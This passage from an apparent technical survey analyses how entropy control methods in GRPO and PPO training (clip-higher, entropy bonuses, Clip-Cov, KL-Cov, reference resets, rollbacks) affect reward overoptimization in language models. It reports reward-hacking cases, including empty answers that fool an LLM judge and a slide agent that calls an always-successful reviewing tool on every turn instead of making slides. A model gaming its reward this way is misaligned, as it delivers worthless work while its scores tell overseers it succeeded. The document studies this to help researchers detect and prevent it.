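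Ordinary GRPO does rescale them, and *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the consequences for image generators trained against learned scoring models. As scores within a group became more similar, GRPO turned the small remaining differences into large advantages. Under one scoring model, the reward kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe over-saturation. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the size of an exploit's lead cancels out.

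Ackermann and colleagues also show how a plateau can end. They trained Pythia models on summarization with a learned reward model and used a larger reward model for gold reward. Under a KL penalty, proxy reward rose and then levelled off, and the gradient norm declined. When they replaced the initial policy in the penalty with the current one, proxy reward rose again. Repeating this several times raised the 1B model's win rate, judged by the gold model, from 62.2 per cent under a fixed penalty to 78.1 per cent. The plateau was therefore not a freeze, because the penalty was limiting the policy before further training became harmful.

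Other runs continued far enough to show a large loss of quality:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training against a language model that answers questions about each response. Long after validation accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing. Adding correct answers to the evaluator's prompt for just 1 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse.
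- *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a run that ended in empty, meaningless responses, about 90 per cent of which the judge marked as correct.
- *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which a model makes slides using several tools. At step 300, the model took two useful actions and then called the same reviewing tool for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1,000, it called that tool on all 35 turns and produced no slides.

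The slide-making run looks most like a policy stuck in one exploit. Its reward combined several signals, including a tool that always reported success, so it is not a clean example of training against a reward model. Its quality was already zero by step 1,000. The two checkpoints, 700 steps apart, show that the policy kept using the same exploit and came to use it more exclusively, but they do not show that the policy had stopped changing.

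No published PPO or GRPO run from 2025 or 2026 seems to track entropy, KL distance and a separate gold reward well past the peak under a learned reward model, although a wider search might find one. Some experiments have most of the necessary parts. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for instance, uses PPO with a large gold reward model, but its KL penalty would make a plateau harder to interpret. Çağatan and Akgün logged entropy and KL distance throughout training but report win rates for whole runs instead of a gold-reward curve.

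*Autorubric* (2026) reports a run in which a language model provided the reward by scoring responses against a list of criteria. The average score on 81 validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45, while entropy declined and KL distance remained bounded. The run lasted only 49 steps and had no separate gold reward. The training score, which was the proxy reward, also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth, so the decline was not overoptimization in the usual sense.

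## Clip-higher, entropy bonuses and what they do to the tail

Developers can keep entropy up in a long run by loosening the clipping in PPO or GRPO, adding an entropy bonus, limiting updates on the tokens that lower entropy most, or restarting from an earlier state. They usually do this to keep a model improving at mathematics or code, where an automatic check provides the reward. If low entropy had stopped a policy from getting worse under a flawed proxy, these methods could restart the decline.

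### Raising the upper clipping limit

*DAPO* (2025) proposed clip-higher after a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B reached only 30 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 47 per cent in DeepSeek's run on the same base model. Entropy fell quickly in the lower-scoring run, and some groups contained nearly identical responses.

The paper attributes part of the entropy collapse to the upper clipping limit. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 gets no further push once it reaches 0.012. The limit never affects a token at 0.9, because it would have to reach an impossible 1.08. In the GRPO run, the tokens that passed the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Clipping therefore mostly slows the rise of unlikely tokens and doesn't stop likely ones from approaching a probability of 1.

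Clip-higher raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.0128 in one round. Because the limit resets every round, the gains compound. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 22 rounds at 20 per cent growth per round and 16 at 28 per cent. With clip-higher, entropy stayed higher, responses were more varied, and accuracy rose from 36 to 38 per cent. The developers left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens to zero.

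Xu and colleagues saw entropy collapse in runs with a single update per batch. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, so clip-higher would have changed nothing in those runs.

A larger gain, from 42 to 50 per cent, came when the developers added dynamic sampling. This method discards zero-variance groups and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. (They added their techniques one after another, so the order affects how much each one seems to contribute.)

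Dynamic sampling matters for the freeze hypothesis because it keeps giving the policy full batches of training signal, however rarely its responses differ, until sampling takes too much compute. With 16 responses per group, ordinary GRPO gets a signal from about 76 of 512 prompts when the policy gives one answer 99 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example. Dynamic sampling would draw about 3,400 prompts to fill the whole batch with informative groups. At 99.9 per cent, it would need about 32,000.

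### How each clipping limit affects entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of clipping by analysing random rewards. If rewards are independent of the responses, every token is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage. Without clipping, the average update then leaves entropy unchanged to first order, so any trend in entropy must come from the clipping.

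For one simplified algorithm, they find that the expected change in entropy at a token position is proportional to

$$p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H) \;-\; p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H)$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the probability of sampling a token that has fallen below the lower limit, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average surprisal of such tokens. The other pair is defined the same way for tokens that have risen above the upper limit. $H$ is the token entropy, the average surprisal of all tokens.

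If the clipped tokens are rarer than average, both brackets are positive. The lower limit then raises entropy because it stops unlikely tokens from becoming even less likely, and the upper limit lowers entropy because it stops them from becoming more likely. For example, if entropy is 0.3 nats, the clipped tokens have a surprisal of 3 nats (a probability of about 5 per cent), and 1 per cent of sampled tokens are past each limit, the two effects cancel. If the upper limit is then loosened so that only 0.2 per cent of tokens are past it, entropy rises.

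The signs depend on the policy. Pretrained language models put most of their probability on a few tokens, so the clipped tokens are rare. The result may not hold for a network with random weights.

According to Park and colleagues, standard clipping tends to lower entropy even under random rewards, and this explains why other researchers saw random rewards improve some models' benchmark scores. That fits the earlier observation that a policy can gain accuracy just by giving its most likely answers more often.

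Random rewards are the extreme case of an uninformative proxy. Late in a run against a learned reward model, the scores within a group may differ by little more than noise, but GRPO still scales them into full-sized advantages. The clipping limits could then determine whether entropy rises or falls, and the policy could drift from the initial policy without earning more proxy reward. Both possibilities are inferences from the random-reward result, which Park and colleagues derived for advantages without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

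### Why a plain entropy bonus does little

Entropy bonuses are standard in reinforcement learning for games and robots, but they have brought language models little or no benefit. Han Shen proposes an explanation in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*. Suppose that training has reached a point where the gradient of reward plus bonus has length at most $g$. The policy's shortfall from the best possible reward is then at most

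$$\frac{g^2}{2\lambda C} + \lambda\,(L\log N - \log M)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on response entropy, $L$ the maximum response length, $N$ the size of the vocabulary, $M$ the number of optimal responses, and $C$ a factor that depends on the policy.

The first term shows the benefit of the bonus. As the gradient shrinks, this term shrinks faster than the corresponding bound without a bonus, which is proportional to $g$. The second term is the bias. A policy that picks every token uniformly at random has an entropy of $L \log N$, while a policy that gives only optimal responses has an entropy of at most $\log M$. The difference between these two values, multiplied by $\lambda$, is how much larger the bonus is for the random policy than for the highest-entropy optimal policy.

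For a language model with responses of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and only a handful of optimal responses, this difference is about 11,900 nats. A coefficient of 0.001 then gives a bias of up to 11.9, so the bound guarantees nothing if the reward is at most 1. In a game with 100 moves and 100 options per move, the difference is about 460 nats, and the same coefficient gives a bias of up to 0.46. Reducing the language model's bias to 0.01 would take a coefficient below one millionth, and dividing by such a small number makes the first term very large.

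The actual shortfall can be much smaller than the bound, so the bound does not prove that a bonus must fail. The dependence on length also changes if the bonus uses average token entropy, as Çağatan and Akgün's did. Averaging divides the effective $\lambda$ by the response length, which removes $L$ from the bias but makes the first term grow with length.

Shen tested the idea on an artificial task with 100,000 possible actions. A plain entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only a few were. In a GRPO run with a constant bonus, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated sharply after step 200, while performance levelled off.

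Shen's alternative, AEnt, measures entropy only over the most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a policy gives two sensible tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over 100,000 others. The full entropy is 0.47 nats, and about a third of it comes from the unlikely tokens. An ordinary bonus pushes the policy towards choosing evenly among all 100,002 tokens. If AEnt keeps only the two sensible tokens, the entropy is 0.30 nats, and the bonus pushes only towards an even choice between those two.

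AEnt also adjusts the weight of the bonus during training, within fixed limits. It raises the weight when the restricted entropy falls below a target range and lowers it when the entropy goes above that range. Shen reports that AEnt consistently improved on the baselines across several mathematics benchmarks.

When the proxy is flawed, this restriction should avoid one problem in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, where the entropy bonus could reward random text. It would not prevent exploits made of likely tokens, such as long, confident answers.

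### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two methods from Cui and colleagues, target the tokens that lower entropy most. Both identify these tokens by their unusually high covariance between log-probability and advantage. Most are already likely, and training is about to make them even more likely. Clip-Cov leaves a small share of these tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps them in but penalizes changes to their probabilities.

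verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, gives the results. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | 32B on AIME 2024 | 32B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
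| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

When entropy levelled off under GRPO, it was still more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. That difference came with an average gain of only 2 points for the 7B model but 6.4 points for the 32B model. Clip-higher greatly improved the 32B model's score on AIME 2024 but lowered its score on MATH-500, which is easier. Clip-Cov scored slightly below GRPO on AMC, another competition set, at both model sizes, despite the page's claim that both covariance methods improved results on every benchmark.

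Both methods need to find the right tokens, but Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between Cui and colleagues' covariance measure and the entropy change at individual tokens. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) predicted entropy changes much better by using the measured logit changes of the entire vocabulary, and were right about whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints. Clip-Cov uses only the sampled tokens, which takes less compute, so the covariance formula can be accurate even if Clip-Cov sometimes picks the wrong tokens.

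### Resetting the reference policy

A KL penalty can stall a long run because it grows as the policy moves away from its reference. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) avoided this by changing the reference during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs.

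When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's running averages. When they continued the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, dropped sharply. In other cases, progress stopped while KL divergence jumped.

They combined the resets with a small KL penalty, an upper clipping limit of 0.4 and a sampling temperature of 1.2. A high temperature alone only delayed entropy collapse. Tightening the lower clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy, as Park and colleagues' analysis predicts, but the model learned less well.

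Each reset also returns the logged KL to zero, because it is now measured from the new reference, even though the policy is still far from the initial one. Adding up the logged values doesn't give the KL from the initial policy, because that total also depends on the directions in which the policy moved.

Suppose a run has eight stretches, each of which moves the policy 25 nats from its latest reference. If the stretches go in unrelated directions, the policy ends up roughly 200 nats from the initial policy. If they all go in the same direction, their values of $d$, 5 each, add up to 40, and the policy ends up roughly 1,600 nats away. In both cases, the logged KL distance never exceeds 25 nats. On the fitted curve with its peak at 25 nats, gold reward is slightly below its starting value at 200 nats, and at 1,600 nats it is below its starting value by 8.6 times the peak gain. Anyone who resets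 the reference while training against a flawed proxy should therefore keep a copy of the initial policy and measure KL distance from that as well.

### Entropy schedules and rollbacks

Li and colleagues' filter, Entrocraft, can make entropy follow a schedule, much as developers already schedule the learning rate. The researchers compared three schedules on Qwen3-4B-Base. One held entropy at 0.5 nats, and the other two lowered it from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, one linearly and the other along a cosine curve.

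With the fixed target, entropy began to swing sharply after 200,000 training samples, and accuracy dropped. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of wrong answers, which the filter uses to raise entropy. Late in the run, each entropy-raising update relied on very few responses. Training remained stable for 400,000 samples with both declining schedules, and the linear one did slightly better.

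The longer runs show how performance changed under each method:

| Accuracy (%) after | 100,000 samples | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: GRPO | 75.2 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH-500: clip-higher | 76.0 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500: Clip-Cov | 76.5 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| MATH-500: Entrocraft | 76.9 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| AIME 2025: GRPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
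| AIME 2025: clip-higher | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| AIME 2025: Clip-Cov | 10.9 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| AIME 2025: Entrocraft | 13.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

Under GRPO, entropy collapsed and accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near 10 per cent. Clip-higher started from about the same accuracy and gained 4 points. Clip-Cov was briefly ahead on MATH-500, but then its entropy exploded and its score on that benchmark fell by 2.2 points, while its AIME score kept rising.

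*Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets entropy fall and intervenes only after a collapse. It trains a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions using web searches and images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per task. An early choice can determine everything the agent does afterwards, so a small loss of entropy at each step can greatly reduce the variety of whole attempts.

They look for a sustained fall in entropy combined with a plateau in reward, then restore the last checkpoint from before the collapse, including the optimizer state, and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. In their main example, they went back to step 20. They scored the resumed run at step 25 with a budget of 75 tool rounds, and a larger budget may itself have raised the score, so it is hard to tell how much the intervention helped.

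This procedure resembles the restart test described earlier, but it begins before the plateau instead of on it. In a run against a flawed proxy, its trigger would also respond to a freeze, because falling entropy and level proxy reward look the same whatever the gold reward is. The rollback could remove a recently adopted exploit, but the stronger bonus would then give the policy another chance to find it, or a worse one.

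### When entropy runs too high

A model can stop improving even when its entropy does not collapse. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with and without clip-higher. With clip-higher, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and unstable after step 100, but accuracy levelled off. The words at the policy's most uncertain positions also became less varied. Early on they included "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they were mostly "so" and "let".

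Changing the upper clipping limit did not remove the plateau. Wu and colleagues call the effect of tuning it marginal, but accuracy on AIME 2024 was considerably higher at a limit of 0.26 (40.6 per cent) than at 0.20 (32.3 per cent).

Wu and colleagues trace the surge in entropy mainly to responses with negative advantages. They propose computing advantages against a quantile of the group's rewards instead of the average. When rewards are binary, this baseline is either 0 or 1. With the quantile set at 0.4, the baseline is 0 if at most 60 per cent of the responses are correct, and training reinforces the correct responses and ignores the rest. On easier problems, where more than 60 per cent are correct, the baseline is 1 and training only penalizes the wrong responses. About 80 per cent of responses end up with zero advantage, and Wu and colleagues report steadier entropy and longer-lasting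 gains.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five attempts to train a 4-billion-parameter search agent. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Responses within each group became alike, so their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled, although nothing on the dashboard looked like a failure.

The second and third attempts used a constant entropy bonus. A small bonus did not prevent the collapse, and a large one produced incoherent text. Verma argues that no constant bonus can work because the pressure on entropy changes during training. The fourth attempt used clip-higher, which delayed the collapse long enough that it looked like a solution. The fifth added Clip-Cov, which excluded about two in every 10,000 tokens from the update, and entropy settled at a moderate level. The guide's overview plot interpolates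 between a few logged values, so it is weak evidence of how entropy moved between them.

Clip-Cov became unstable in Yu and colleagues' comparison of six methods. The MATH500 accuracy of a 7B model trained with it fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. The paper's results table gives 72.8 per cent for the step 3,600 checkpoint, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the model clearly failed. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed final answer dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent.

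During the failure, nearly every response was wrong, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from. Clip-Cov's filter was also mostly inactive. The policy therefore lost its training signal at the lowest possible reward. This kind of plateau can occur even if the responses are not identical. The reward was correct throughout, so this was not overoptimization. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, so they cannot say how often Clip-Cov fails this way.

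### Good accuracy with almost no entropy

The same comparison included GTPO, which limits the entropy growth caused by penalizing confident responses. GTPO drove token entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7B model still finished with 71.0 per cent on MATH500, compared with 71.8 per cent for GRPO. The 3B model finished with 61.0 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for GRPO.

Low entropy reduced the range of problems that the models could solve with repeated attempts. Before training, the 7B model solved 94.8 per cent of problems at least once in 64 attempts. That share fell to 93.0 per cent under GRPO and 89.6 per cent under GTPO. So a policy can lose nearly all its token entropy and keep most of its ordinary accuracy, but become less likely to find an unusual solution.

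Yu and colleagues also found that wrong responses generally had higher token entropy than correct ones, even on the same problems. Raising average entropy can therefore preserve uncertainty in failed attempts without adding new ways to solve a problem. With a flawed proxy, the extra entropy matters mainly if it produces responses with different proxy rewards. If it only varies the wording around a fixed answer, a reward that checks the answer gives every response the same score, so there is still no signal.

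### Restoring exploration under a flawed proxy

We mostly have to infer how these methods would affect an overoptimized policy, because their developers tested them mainly with rewards for verified correctness. *DAPO* uses this kind of reward because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking.

In Li and colleagues' runs, keeping entropy up let the policy keep improving after GRPO had stalled. The reward was correct, so further changes to the policy raised accuracy. But if a policy had already passed its gold-reward peak, moving further towards higher proxy reward would probably lower gold reward. Entropy collapse would have limited the damage by freezing the policy, and restoring exploration would remove that protection.

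Higher entropy could make the policy switch to a worse exploit much sooner. In the earlier example, the policy nearly always writes exploit A, but the worse exploit B scores slightly higher. If the policy departs from A 1 per cent of the time, the entropy of the choice between A and everything else is 0.056 nats. Holding entropy at 0.2 nats would raise the departures to about 5 per cent. If B remained the same fraction of these departures, it would become five times as likely. Under exact gradients, if B had a starting probability of one in a thousand before this increase, the wait before it took over would fall from about 5,000 time units to about 1,000.

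Clip-higher would have a smaller direct effect in this example, because it can only speed up an exploit that the policy already samples. If B grew by the maximum amount every round, going from 0.001 to 0.5 would take 26 rounds instead of 35. Saving nine rounds hardly matters if B appears once in 10,000 steps. Over a long run, however, clip-higher could keep B from becoming that rare.

Exploration could help a policy stuck on a poor exploit if the proxy scores some better response higher. It should help most after developers have corrected the reward. If Rahman and colleagues had switched to an answer key in their collapsed science run, the policy would still have had to produce a correct answer before training could reinforce one. With 512 responses per step, a correct answer that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about every 20 steps. If restored exploration raised its frequency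 to one in 100, about five would appear in each step.

Exploration would help much less while the vote remained in place, and methods that monitor token entropy might not detect the problem. Token entropy was very high in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed run, so Entrocraft's filter would have acted to lower it, and Long-MDR's trigger, which responds to falling entropy, might not have fired.

The direct evidence from flawed proxies is mixed. Overoptimization still occurred with Çağatan and Akgün's entropy bonus, probably mainly because there was no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues' reference resets improved gold reward, but the resets began on a plateau before the peak, so we can't infer from them what a reset would do after the peak.

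Verma's guide mentions a search agent whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. The reward combined several measures of the agent's behaviour. Verma's remedy was to make those parts of the reward depend on a correct answer, which fixes the proxy without adjusting exploration.
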